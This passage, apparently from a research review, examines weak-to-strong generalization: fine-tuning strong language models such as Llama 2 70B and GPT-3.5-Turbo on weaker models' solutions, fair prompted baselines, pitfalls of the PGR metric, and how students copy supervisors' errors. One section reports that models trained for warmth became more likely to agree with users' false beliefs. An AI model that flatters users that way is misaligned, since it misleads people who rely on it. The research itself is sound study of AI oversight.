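Somerstep and colleagues also trained both students on maths problems from GSM8K and MATH, using the weak-model solutions that Yang and colleagues had collected. GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore learned from the same three supervisors as Llama 2 70B. Plain fine-tuning on these solutions did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo on either dataset, whichever supervisor wrote them, and it often left the model substantially worse than before training.

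The comparison here is with zero-shot prompting. That would have been a misleadingly low baseline for Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, but OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5-Turbo as a chat model, so it could attempt a maths problem without examples. When its score after fine-tuning falls below the zero-shot baseline, it has lost performance that a user could get by prompting the original model.

GPT-4o also graded the maths answers, this time with the reference solutions. An answer earned a point only if both its result and its reasoning matched the reference. A grader this strict might reject a correct solution that takes a different route, but that would probably hurt the untrained model more, because the supervisors had trained on reference solutions from these datasets and would have passed on the layout and methods of those solutions. The grading is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in GPT-3.5-Turbo's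 score.

Training GPT-4o-mini on refined solutions worked better than training it on the original weak ones, but still brought only limited gains. A student that already solves most of the problems has little to learn from a much weaker supervisor's solutions.

All the students in these experiments were fine-tuned through OpenAI's hosted service. Outsiders cannot inspect the trained model's weights, so they cannot examine what the training changed inside it. Customers also cannot change the loss function, and the drops in accuracy might be smaller with other settings. The service is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 70B also scored well below its few-shot baseline after LoRA training on solutions by two of the same supervisors.

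### Style training in later models

Researchers have since found that style training can reduce accuracy even without weak supervision. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five language models of different sizes and designs to give warmer, more empathetic responses. On tasks where mistakes could do harm, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models'. The warm models promoted conspiracy theories, got facts wrong and gave problematic medical advice. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly when the user expressed sadness.

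These results suggest that training a model to adopt a style can lower its accuracy even when nobody is trying to teach it from a weak model. But warmth, unlike pirate talk, can affect what a model tells people. A model that learns to comfort sad users may also learn to avoid contradicting them.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes the explanation that warmth lowers accuracy. The original study compared a warm model with the same model before fine-tuning, so the two differed both in tone and in whether they had trained on the new data. Fine-tuning on a set of conversations can lower accuracy whatever their tone, because they differ from the model's earlier training data. The 2026 paper therefore adds a control model trained on the same conversations without the warm rewriting. If the control loses as much accuracy as the warm model, the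 data caused the loss, not the warmth.

That control used conversations from ShareGPT, a collection that ChatGPT users made public around 2023. A 2023 chatbot's answers may be weaker than those a recent model would write. Some of the accuracy loss that researchers attribute to tone could therefore come from fine-tuning on weaker outputs, an effect these experiments were not designed to study.

Somerstep and colleagues did not run this kind of control for the pirate task. It would involve training GPT-3.5-Turbo on answers that Falcon wrote to the same 100 questions in its ordinary voice. If content scores fell just as far, the persona would not have contributed to the loss. A smaller drop would mean that the pirate instruction caused some of the damage, perhaps by leading Falcon to write shorter and more careless answers.

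## What counts as a fair prompted baseline

Fine-tuning can seem to improve or damage a model depending on how the original model was prompted. After training on Gemma 2B's maths solutions, Llama 2 70B scored 11 points higher on GSM8K than its best zero-shot score before training, but 27 or 35 points lower than its few-shot score, depending on the examples in the prompt. Anyone who reports a gain or loss over prompting therefore has to justify their choice of prompt.

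A reasonable standard is the score a competent user could get by prompting the strong model before fine-tuning, given the same information the fine-tuning used. A careless prompt makes fine-tuning look better than it is, while a prompt built using correct answers makes it look worse if the fine-tuning had only the weaker model's answers.

### Prompt and scoring choices

Examples in the prompt matter most for a pretrained model that has not learned to follow instructions. Burns and colleagues note that even the base version of GPT-4 does not readily follow them. Such a model continues text, so after a question with no examples it may write another question instead of a solution. A few solved examples show it that a solution should come next. A chat model usually doesn't need them.

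Adding examples doesn't guarantee a good score, though. On OlympicArena, a set of very hard problems from several subjects, Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B four solutions written by Llama 3 8B Instruct. The large model then solved 27 of 313 problems, while the small one solved 37 with no examples. Yang and colleagues don't report a zero-shot score for the large model, so a prompt without examples might have done better, and running both kinds takes little work.

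It also matters who writes the examples in the prompt. In the 2023 classification experiments, prompts with weakly labelled examples did worse than prompts with correctly labelled ones. Weak examples make the comparison fair, because the fine-tuned student also learns only from weak outputs. Expert examples address a separate practical question, whether a handful of correct solutions helps more than thousands of weak ones. A student that loses to an expert prompt may have lost only because the prompt contained better information.

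When the examples come from a weak model, the baseline also depends on which ones are drawn. If about a quarter of Gemma's solutions were right, as its test score suggests, nearly a third of random sets of four would contain no correct solution (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). Averaging over five or ten draws would be more reliable than using one, and the spread between them is worth reporting.

Small changes in wording can also affect the score. Telling Llama 2 70B to think step by step raised its zero-shot GSM8K score by 6 points. In Yang and colleagues' prompt, this instruction comes just before the word "Answer:", which may have led the model to write a bare number straight away. Placing the instruction after that word might have worked better.

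Chat models also have a *chat template*, the fixed layout of the conversations they were trained on, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Without the template, a chat model receives text unlike its training as an assistant, and its score can fall for reasons unrelated to ability. A pretrained model may never have been trained on those markers, so using the template can lower its score.

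Scoring programs tend to favour the fine-tuned student. A supervisor trained on a dataset's own solutions usually ends its answers in that dataset's format, and the student learns to do the same. A program that searches for the expected closing phrase will then extract nearly all of the student's answers but miss some correct ones from the prompted baseline. Length limits also favour the student if the weak outputs are short. Suppose a limit cuts off 20% of the baseline's solutions, and 60% of those would have been correct. The limit then lowers the baseline's score by 12 points without affecting a student that learned to write briefly.

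A fair comparison also gives the fine-tuned student a good prompt. If only the original model gets examples in its prompt, part of the apparent loss from fine-tuning may come from the missing examples. The cleanest design tests both models with and without the examples.

### Choosing a prompt without the test answers

With the better examples, Yang and colleagues raised the prompted score by 7.6 points to 64.06%, or 100 more correct answers out of 1,319 questions. They say they selected these examples carefully but do not explain how. They add that good examples are hard to find in a weak-to-strong setting, and they leave that problem aside.

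Trying many prompts on the test questions and keeping the best inflates the score. If ten prompts are equally good and their measured scores have independent random errors with standard error s, the best score will on average be about 1.5s too high. Near a score of 50%, that is about 2 points on the GSM8K test, 3.4 points on a test of 500 questions and nearly 8 points on a test of 100. The real inflation is smaller because all ten prompts are tested on the same questions, so their errors overlap. Selection alone can't explain the 7.6-point improvement on GSM8K, so the second set of examples was probably better, though perhaps not by the full amount.

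Researchers normally choose a prompt using a separate set of questions with known answers, but the premise of weak-to-strong research is that nobody has those answers. They can instead choose the prompt whose results agree best with the weak outputs, or average over random draws. Whichever rule they use should also apply to training. On their language tasks, Burns and colleagues chose when to stop training based on agreement with held-out weak labels. When they used correct labels instead, which they call cheating, PGR was about 10 percentage points higher.

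A better prompt also leaves less for training to add. Yang and colleagues used the improved examples to generate new solutions with Llama 2 70B, kept those whose final answers matched Gemma's, and trained the model on them. The score rose from 64.06% to 64.75%, a gain of nine questions. Changing the examples had raised it by more than ten times as much. The better prompt alone also beat their best result from fine-tuning on filtered solutions with the original examples, which was 60.12%.

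### Prompting and fine-tuning in the 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues made the most direct early comparison, on seven classification tasks covering science questions, two kinds of reading comprehension, social situations and three sets of ethical judgements. They wrote one short instruction per task and compared three ways of using the same weak supervisor: putting five weakly labelled examples in the prompt, plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, and fine-tuning with the added confidence term.

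In the paper that introduced weak-to-strong generalization, prompting the largest students matched or beat plain fine-tuning on the weak model's outputs for tasks with fixed labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence term still generally beat prompting.

The comparison somewhat favored the confidence term. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, although they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process. Their prompts, however, were simple first attempts. For one ethics dataset, they told the model only that there is a statement, and that it should respond with 1 if the statement is "correct or just" and 0 otherwise.

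The confidence term also uses information that the prompts lacked, which is that the experimenters had balanced the datasets between yes and no. It turns the student's own predictions into yes-or-no targets, with a cutoff that makes exactly half of each batch a yes. A prompted model that answers yes too often would benefit from the same correction, but apparently did not get it. Burns and colleagues report that balancing the targets made little difference in most settings and a significant difference in a few, so it probably does not account for the whole advantage.

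We can't conclude much about generated text from this result, because the plain method is the usual starting point there, the confidence term has no natural equivalent, and the strong models are now much easier to prompt.

### Whether the student has to beat the untrained model

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper with the pirate experiments, judges success by comparison with the strong model before fine-tuning. Somerstep and colleagues criticize Burns and colleagues for leaving out this comparison, but Burns and colleagues did include it for the seven tasks and in the zero-shot chess scores.

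There is a good argument for their criterion that does not depend on which comparisons anyone ran. Suppose a strong model scores 60 when prompted and its supervisor scores 30. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, a student trained to match the weak labels would imitate them perfectly and have a PGR of zero. As the student falls from 60 to 30, it passes 45, where its PGR is still well above zero. It outperforms its supervisor at that point only because it has not finished learning to copy it. PGR does not distinguish this student from one that rose from 20 to 45, although training made the first student worse and the second better.

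On its own, however, the criterion can be too lenient. To be useful, a student has to beat both the model it was fine-tuned from and its teacher. If it beats only the first, nobody would want to use it, since the teacher is better and cheaper.

Burns and colleagues give the prompted score less weight because their models' pretraining data included text similar to many of the test tasks. They call this *pretraining leakage* and conjecture that it helps prompting more than fine-tuning. A future system might gain its superhuman abilities from reinforcement learning rather than from such text.

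Burns and colleagues report one experiment without this leakage. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two vision models that had learned from images without any category labels. They froze each student and trained only a final linear layer on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images. AlexNet classified 56.6% of test images correctly, while the students reached 60.7% and 64.2%. When trained on correct labels instead, the students reached 63.7% and 74.9%.

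Here weak training drew out knowledge that prompting could not, because these models take no prompts. The experiment therefore cannot test the conjecture, which is about how much leakage helps prompting relative to fine-tuning. Because the models were frozen, training also could not damage what they had learned before. Testing the conjecture would need tasks that a model can attempt from a prompt and that differ in how much related text was in its pretraining data. Burns and colleagues list such a test as future work.

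Even if the conjecture is right, it gives no reason to leave out the prompted baseline. If prompting fails on a task because the model has read nothing like it, the baseline will be low, and any improvement from training will count as a gain over it. But the conjecture would mean that a loss on school maths today from training on a weaker model's outputs is only weak evidence of a loss on superhuman tasks later.

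A stronger objection to the criterion is that prompting cannot reliably achieve some goals. A developer may want a behaviour to hold in every conversation, but a model may stop following its initial instruction when the conversation is long or the user asks for the opposite. Other behaviours are hard to describe, and training on many examples may be the only practical way to convey them. For goals like these, a trained student may be worth having even if it answers some questions worse than the prompted model. The comparison should still include the prompted model, instructed to behave as desired and tested on how often it does.

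Somerstep and colleagues' experiments lack this baseline. They tested the untrained models without any mention of pirates, and expected them to score poorly on style. The low style score is therefore weak evidence of what prompting could achieve. The missing baseline is already a step in their refinement method, which uses weak few-shot prompting to produce the training text. Scoring that prompting on the test questions would have shown whether the later training was needed.

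When models are judged on both style and content, "outperform" also needs a definition. In one comparison, Llama 2 7B supervised GPT-4o-mini, and the test questions came from TruthfulQA. When GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on the weak answers first and then supervised GPT-4o-mini, the final student scored 8.42 for style but only 3.79 for content. When GPT-4o-mini trained on a mixture of weak answers and its own, it scored 2.38 for style and 7.92 for content, so neither student is better overall. One workable rule is to set the level of style that the application needs and compare content among the models that reach it, including prompted ones.

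### When the ceiling is below the baseline

PGR uses the strong model's score after fine-tuning on correct outputs as the ceiling on its performance. For a recent chat model, this ceiling may be too low. The developer has already trained the model on large amounts of worked solutions and feedback, and further training on a dataset's short reference answers can lower its score below what it achieves with a prompt.

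In a hypothetical case, the weak supervisor scores 60, and the strong model scores 85 when prompted without fine-tuning and 78 after fine-tuning on correct solutions. A student trained on the supervisor's outputs scores 76. That is 9 points below the prompted model, even though the student's PGR is (76 − 60) / (78 − 60) = 0.89, which looks like near-complete success. To match the prompted model, the student would need a PGR of (85 − 60) / (78 − 60) = 1.39.

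If fine-tuning on correct outputs leaves the model scoring below the supervisor, the sign of PGR reverses. With a supervisor score of 60 and a ceiling of 55, the denominator is −5, so a student that scores 50 gets a PGR of +2 and one that scores 65 gets −1. If the ceiling equals the supervisor's score, PGR is undefined.

Weak-to-strong researchers have reported hints of this problem more often than they have measured it cleanly. In preliminary tests with Llama 3 70B, Yang and colleagues found that updating the model brought little improvement or did harm, but they gave no figures. The clearest recent measurement comes from outside weak-to-strong research. In 2026, Munjal and colleagues compared pretrained models with their instruction-trained versions and found that Llama 3 70B did much better on zero-shot GSM8K before its developer's instruction training than after it. Adding solved examples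 to the prompt closed the gap. This shows that training on good data can leave a model below its earlier prompted score, and that one change to the prompt can remove the difference. The instruction-trained model is not quite the weak-to-strong ceiling, however, because the developer's data covered far more than school maths.

Correct training data had a similar effect on part of the test in the 2023 chess experiments. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct moves for up to 50,000 puzzles, all of them easy. The models beat their zero-shot scores on the test as a whole, but on puzzles with a difficulty rating of 2000 or more, they did about as well as before training or slightly worse. People supervising a very capable system may have correct answers only for easy problems, so a reference model trained on those answers could be a poor guide to what the system can do on hard ones.

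One remedy is to use the strong model's best well-supported score as the reference point, whichever method produced it. Yuan and colleagues did something similar when they used reinforcement learning to set their ceiling. If no method beats the prompt, training on the weak model's outputs has no gap to recover, and plain scores are more informative than PGR.

### Which papers report the untrained student

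Only some papers on generative tasks report how the strong model scores when prompted, before any fine-tuning. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to pick out details such as restaurant names from requests to a home assistant. The score combines word-level and character-level matches, with a maximum of 1. Five small supervisors scored between 0.651 and 0.680, and the ceiling was 0.748. The main results give no score for Llama 2 7B before this training, although the team had already written a prompt that lists and describes the details to look for.

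Some of these students scored at or below the level of their supervisors. With TinyLlama as the supervisor, the student averaged 0.667 over three runs, against the supervisor's 0.676. Adding a confidence term lowered the student's average to 0.658, for a PGR of −0.25. The runs varied too much for either shortfall to be conclusive. With OPT-1.3B, PGR averaged −0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.72. It is also unclear from these figures whether training harmed Llama 2 7B. The pretrained model may well have started lower because the output format was unfamiliar, so it could have improved and still scored below its supervisor.

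Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, tested small models from the GPT-1 and GPT-2 generation. The safety and legal tasks use classification, but the toxicity task has the model continue a piece of text. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model (lower is better). Without a score for the student before training, we can't tell whether the weak model's outputs reduced its toxicity, or by how much. The reported performance gap recovered (PGR) also appears to be wrong. These scores give 0.037 / 0.059, or 0.63, but the paper reports 0.373, which is the share of the gap that remained.

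Classification work commonly omits the prompted baseline too. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes no prompted score in its main results, even though its method relies on prompting. The method collects the strong model's answers to a four-example prompt, checks them against correct answers from an additional dataset, and trains the model to predict which questions it can answer. On those questions, the model's answers replace the weak labels. A prompted baseline would show how much of the final accuracy the model had before fine-tuning.

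The table covers the papers with generative tasks.

| Paper | Generative task | Score for the strong model before weak training |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Chess moves | Zero-shot, in an appendix |
| Yang and colleagues | Maths solutions | Weak few-shot in the main results, zero-shot in an appendix |
| Somerstep and colleagues | Pirate persona, analogies, maths | Zero-shot, with no instruction to adopt the style |
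| Yuan and colleagues | Maths solutions | Yes, on every benchmark discussed here |
| Shi and colleagues | Maths solutions | None for Llama 3 70B |
| Cui and colleagues | Details from spoken requests | None in the main results |
| Ye and colleagues | Continuations of text | None in the main results |

The missing scores would have been cheap to obtain, since they require no training. A paper on a generative weak-to-strong experiment should report:

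- the scores of the supervisor, the untrained strong model, the student and the ceiling model on the same test questions;
- zero-shot and weak few-shot results for both the untrained model and the student, with several random draws of examples;
- the exact prompts, the chat template and the length limit, and how many answers from each model were cut off or unreadable;
- any correct answers that influenced the choice of prompt, training settings or stopping point;
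- for a style or other behaviour, how the untrained model does when instructed to adopt it;
- the gain over prompting in points, with its uncertainty, next to PGR, and no PGR at all if the ceiling is not clearly above both the supervisor and the prompted model.

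## How the student copies weak errors and weak reasoning

After training on Gemma 2B's 7,000 solutions, Llama 2 70B scored 27 points lower on GSM8K than it did with four of those solutions in its prompt. Roughly three quarters of the 7,000 solutions were probably wrong. Training only on the correct ones recovered more than half of the loss, but the student still scored 10 points below the prompted model.

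### What the loss rewards in a wrong solution

Yang and colleagues give a real example of a weak solution. In the problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many, so John has 2 × 10 + 5 = 25. The supervisor's solution left out the doubling and gave 10 + 5 = 15.

The table shows how the training loss applies to each piece of this text, for a student that would usually get the problem right. The probabilities are invented, and each piece counts as one token for simplicity. The last column, 1 − p, measures how hard a training step pushes up the student's internal score for that token.

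| What the supervisor wrote next | Student's probability p | Loss (−log p) | Push (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10", where a correct solution needs 20 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| "+5" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| "=15" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "The answer is 15" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Only the first piece is a mistake. After "10+5", 15 is the right sum, and the student already gives it a high probability, so training on the correct arithmetic changes the student very little. About 94% of the loss comes from the supervisor's mistake, which is the one place where the two models disagree. When a student is better than its supervisor, many of their disagreements will be like this one, and most of the others will be differences of style.

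The wrong step also affects what the student learns from the steps after it. The loss on each later token is computed with the mistake already in the context, so the student practises continuing from it instead of noticing it. Training would penalise a student that wrote "10+5=15" and then went back to account for "twice", because this departs from the supervisor's text. In a longer solution, every line after an early mistake can follow correctly from the line before and still be useless for answering the question.

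The later steps follow almost automatically from the first wrong token, so training that makes this token more likely also makes the whole wrong solution more likely. With the numbers in the table, the student writes this solution with probability 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 9%. If training raises the first probability to 0.50 and changes nothing else, the solution's probability rises to about 44%.

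Small increases in the error rate per step also add up over a long solution. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and any wrong step spoils the answer. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step wrong 2% of the time solves 82% of such problems, while one that gets each step wrong 5% of the time solves 60%.

A single wrong label pushes the student towards the error less than a wrong written solution does. Suppose the question is whether 15 is the right answer, and an unsure supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.55. If the student gives it 0.10, the push towards "yes" is the difference, 0.45. In the written solution the push was 0.90, and it would have been the same however unsure the supervisor was. With a label, the student also has to work out its own reasoning instead of copying faulty steps.

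The way researchers generate a weak model's outputs can make its mistakes more regular. Yuan and colleagues had their supervisors write the most probable token at every step, and Burns and colleagues did the same for chess moves. If a supervisor gives the wrong reading of "twice" a probability of 0.55 whenever the word comes up, this procedure produces the wrong reading every time instead of 55% of the time. The student then sees a consistent rule rather than a mixture of right and wrong solutions. However, a wrong solution usually contains some correct steps, unlike a wrong yes-or-no label.

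### Imitation in classification, chess and reward modelling

The most detailed measurements of copying come from the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues. Their tasks were yes-or-no questions, single chess moves and reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer). None of these tasks involves a chain of written steps, so the experiments show how students learn a supervisor's mistakes but not how a mistake in one step of a solution leads to mistakes in later steps.

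In reward modelling, the accuracy of a student much larger than its supervisor often rose at first, then began to fall well before the student had seen every training example once. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically kept rising throughout training. Each example was new to the larger student, so it must have learned something general about the supervisor's errors rather than memorised repeated examples, as models usually do when they overfit.

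Burns and colleagues estimated the damage from training too long on weak labels by stopping training at the point where the student did best on correct labels. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. Choosing the stopping point from the best of many noisy scores slightly exaggerates these gains. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against long training on weak labels, based on theory and experiments with classifiers.

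Burns and colleagues also found that students agreed with their supervisors on new questions more often than the supervisors were right, which one would not expect if the students had learned only the correct answers. This happened in all three kinds of task, often by a noticeable margin. For example, if a supervisor gets 70% of test questions right and the student gives the same answer as the supervisor on 80%, at least 10 points of that agreement must come from the 30% that the supervisor gets wrong, so the student shares at least a third of its mistakes.

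The student can make the same mistake as its supervisor without having copied it. Some questions are hard for both models, and two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer. A cleaner test would compare the student with a model of the same size and similar accuracy that never saw the supervisor's labels.

On the language tasks and in reward modelling, larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did. Simple copying doesn't easily explain this, because larger models have more capacity to fit their training data and so should have copied the most. On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor is right, so the larger students were right more often where the supervisor was wrong, even though they were trained on its wrong answers. What they had learned in pretraining apparently counteracted the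 wrong labels.

This resistance did not bring the same benefit in chess, where the model generated text. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student got larger, and with the smallest supervisors a larger student was hardly more accurate than a smaller one.

Further experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest that students improve less on their supervisors when the supervisors' mistakes are easier to predict. In one, the students were simple classifiers that used a language model's internal features, and the supervisors were classifiers that used only some of those features. Such a student can reproduce its supervisor exactly, and the students were barely more accurate than their supervisors. When the experimenters instead flipped correct labels at random, at the same error rate, students became much more accurate than the labels. When the labels contained both kinds of error, students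 corrected the random errors but copied the predictable ones.

In a more extreme version, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's opinion. Average PGR on these tasks dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002.

Overlooking "twice" is a predictable mistake of this kind, because a short rule describes it. A slip in multiplying two large numbers is closer to random. A student would therefore probably learn the first more readily than the second, though these experiments did not test worked solutions. A student can also fit mistakes in its training data without repeating them elsewhere. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes this as benign overfitting, in which the student overfits the supervisor's mistakes but still generalises better on the test.

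### How much of the maths loss comes from wrong answers

The best evidence on wrong answers in maths solutions comes from Yang and colleagues, who used the correct answers to filter the training data. They trained Llama 2 70B either on all of a supervisor's GSM8K solutions or only on those with the right final answer. They then repeated the comparison with solutions that Llama 2 70B wrote itself when prompted with four of the supervisor's solutions as examples. Scores are in percent.

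| Supervisor | Prompted baseline | All weak solutions | Correct weak solutions | All of the strong model's own | The strong model's own, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 56.48 | 29.04 | 46.40 | 58.61 | 63.86 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.06 | 42.38 | 54.21 | 59.14 | 64.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.56 | 61.33 | 67.55 | 62.32 | 66.64 |

With Gemma as the supervisor, dropping the wrong answers raised the score by 17.4 points, from 29.04% to 46.40%. Replacing Gemma's correct solutions with the strong model's own correct solutions raised it by another 17.5 points, to 63.86%. By this measure, wrong answers account for about half the difference in score between the worst training data and the best.

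Removing the wrong answers recovered 63% of the loss relative to the prompted baseline. The remaining loss of 10.1 points is about five times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of test questions. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, the remaining loss was 4.9 points. With Mistral, training on correct weak solutions scored 6 points higher than prompting, and which of the two models had written the solutions made no clear difference.

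In the one case where a student scored below its teacher, on MATH, removing wrong answers from the training data raised the student's score above the teacher's. After training on only Gemma's 644 correct solutions, the student scored 15.6% instead of 10.0%, and PGR rose from −26% to +65%. The new score is also 3 points above the student's prompted baseline, but a gap that size on 500 questions could be chance.

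Yuan and colleagues found a larger reversal with their 0.5B supervisor. Training on only the solutions with correct answers raised the 7B student's MATH score from 60.2% to 69.2%, while training on the full set lowered it to 52.0%. Wrong answers were enough to account for the whole loss in this experiment, unlike in the GSM8K one with Gemma.

### What else changes when the wrong answers go

Keeping only correct answers also shrinks the dataset. Yang and colleagues do not give the sizes for GSM8K, but if each model was as accurate on these problems as on the test set, about 1,760 of Gemma's 7,000 solutions would be correct, and about 3,950 of the strong model's own. A student that trains on 1,760 solutions makes a quarter as many updates, so it has less opportunity to drift from its original abilities. This could explain some of the 17-point improvement. Training on 1,760 randomly chosen unfiltered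 solutions would separate the effect of dataset size from that of correctness, but the analysis lacks such a control.

The remaining questions are also easier, because Gemma could solve them. Shi and colleagues measured a similar effect on MATH when they kept only questions that a supervisor repeatedly answered the same way. As they made the filter stricter, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on the dataset's five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability questions fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Past a certain point, stricter filtering made students worse even though more of the answers were right. The easier questions may therefore have held back the students trained on Gemma's correct solutions, so the harm from wrong answers could be larger than 17 points.

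A solution can also reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning. Yang and colleagues checked for this in the datasets from their practical filter, which kept questions where the supervisor and the prompted strong model agreed on the answer. They had GPT-4o check up to 1,000 solutions from each dataset and count a solution as sound only if no step contained an error. On MATH the filter left too little data, so they added unfiltered solutions for Gemma and Mistral. The figures are percentages of solutions, with the supervisor's first and the strong model's second where they differ.

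| Dataset and supervisor | Correct final answer | Sound working, supervisor's text | Sound working, strong model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 89.82 | 72.50 | 76.50 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2B | 87.97 | 73.10 | 73.80 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 92.38 | 80.10 | 77.90 |
| MATH, Llama 2 7B | 46.11 | 32.04 | 39.22 |
| MATH, Gemma 2B | 30.40 / 31.90 | 26.30 | 29.90 |
| MATH, Mistral 7B | 24.75 / 25.25 | 21.50 | 25.60 |

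If sound working always leads to the right answer, at least one in six of Gemma's correct GSM8K answers (14.87 of 87.97 points) followed working that contained an error. GPT-4o's check of the working is imperfect. In the last row, the strong model's solutions have sound working slightly more often than they have correct answers, which could come from sampling or from errors that GPT-4o missed.

The same filtered data allow a better comparison than the one based on correct answers. On GSM8K, one student trained on Gemma's solutions and another on solutions from the strong model, Llama 2 70B. Both sets covered the same questions and reached the same final answers, so they were identical in size and difficulty. The student trained on Gemma's solutions scored 42.91%, and the other scored 59.21%. Copied mistakes can hardly explain this 16-point gap, because the reasoning was sound almost equally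 often in both sets. The most likely remaining cause is that Gemma's text is less like what Llama 2 70B would write itself.

### Training on nothing but wrong solutions

Yuan and colleagues trained on wrong solutions alone, using three pairs of models from the Qwen2.5 family. If wrong solutions were purely harmful, this should severely harm performance. The table gives average scores over five reasoning benchmarks, in percent.

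| Student and supervisor | Before training | All solutions | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, 1.5B supervisor | 30.71 | 45.57 | 50.76 | 43.77 |
| 14B student, 7B supervisor | 35.91 | 50.02 | 53.18 | 50.28 |
| 32B student, 14B supervisor | 38.92 | 58.73 | 59.83 | 55.94 |

Every student trained on wrong answers alone improved by at least 13 points. Correct answers were better still. (The paper's text claims that wrong answers alone beat the full set for the 7B student, but the scores show the opposite.)

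One competition problem illustrates how a student could benefit from a solution with a wrong final answer, by learning the method without the error. The problem asks for the last digit of the number of ways to build certain chains of nested sets. The supervisor found the right formula but mistakenly treated 5¹⁰ as ending in 0. The student used a wrong formula before training, but afterward it used the supervisor's method and got the arithmetic right.

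These supervisors were weak mainly in size. Reinforcement learning had taught them to write long worked solutions, which their students had not learned to do. On MATH, the 7B and 14B supervisors scored 77.8% and 80.6%, far above their students' 62.2% and 60.4% before training, and the 1.5B supervisor scored about the same as its student. The wrong-answer experiment did not include the 0.5B supervisor, whose unfiltered solutions had made its student worse. So the results show that wrong solutions from a competent supervisor can be useful, but not whether this holds when the supervisor is much worse than the student.

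The same caution applies to *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), which mostly used a teacher stronger than the students. *Shape of Thought* trained smaller models on either correct or wrong solutions from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. On GSM8K, with 594 solutions of each kind, Gemma 2 2B reached 40% after training on wrong solutions and 38% after training on correct ones, compared with 25% from a four-example prompt. These are the best scores at any point in training, so they overstate how well the students did.

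Training on wrong solutions worked much less well on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target exactly. Three small models scored 16% to 21% after training on wrong solutions and 34% to 38% after training on correct ones. A wrong Countdown solution may contain little that transfers, because the whole task is to find a combination that works. Even with wrong solutions, all three models scored higher than they did when prompted with four examples.

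Chandra and colleagues also checked by hand ten solutions with wrong final answers and ten with correct ones. Six of the wrong solutions had only minor problems, and four of the correct ones were fundamentally flawed. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that sorting by final answer can make so little difference because both groups contain good and bad reasoning. Several other experiments pair deliberately incorrect reasoning with a correct final answer. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) cites earlier findings that models can do better after such training. Those findings offer limited reassurance here because a weak supervisor's mistakes usually come with a wrong answer.

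The kind of mistake also seems to matter. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, which found that language models tolerate many isolated slips in training data but are very sensitive to logical errors that corrupt every later step. Overlooking "twice" is a logical error of this kind, because every later step depends on the wrong reading.

Training loss is a poor indicator of the damage. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared students trained on long solutions from two strong models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. The students trained on DeepSeek solutions had much lower training loss but did worse on reasoning benchmarks than those trained on gpt-oss solutions. Training on selected subsets of the DeepSeek solutions improved the average score on five benchmarks by 3.6%. The paper attributes the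 difference between the two groups to patterns of reasoning in the solutions, which suggests that students can pick up unhelpful habits from capable teachers too.

To find out how much bad reasoning a model can tolerate, Chandra and colleagues prompted the 27B model to write thoroughly flawed solutions. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed solution uses a square root and a cube root and gets 9.26 instead of 3. They mixed such solutions with ones that reached correct answers, trained Gemma 2 2B on the mixture, and tested it on 500 MATH problems.

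| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Best score on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Without any training, the model scored 12% zero-shot and 17% with four examples in its prompt. Making a quarter of the training solutions flawed removed most of the benefit of training, and when half were flawed, the student scored below its few-shot baseline. A weak supervisor rarely makes errors as absurd as taking the square root of the number of lemons, so real weak outputs should do less damage at the same error rate. But Gemma 2B probably got about three quarters of its GSM8K training problems wrong, and Llama 2 70B had far more ability to lose.

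## How fine-tuning erases or hides what the model could already do

On GSM8K, Llama 2 70B scored 16 points lower after training on Gemma 2B's filtered solutions than after training on its own, and copied mistakes explain little of that gap. The more likely cause is the effect of unfamiliar text on abilities the model already had. Researchers call the loss of such abilities *forgetting* and usually measure it as a fall in benchmark scores, though a score can fall even when the model still has the ability.

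### Lost, unused or unreadable

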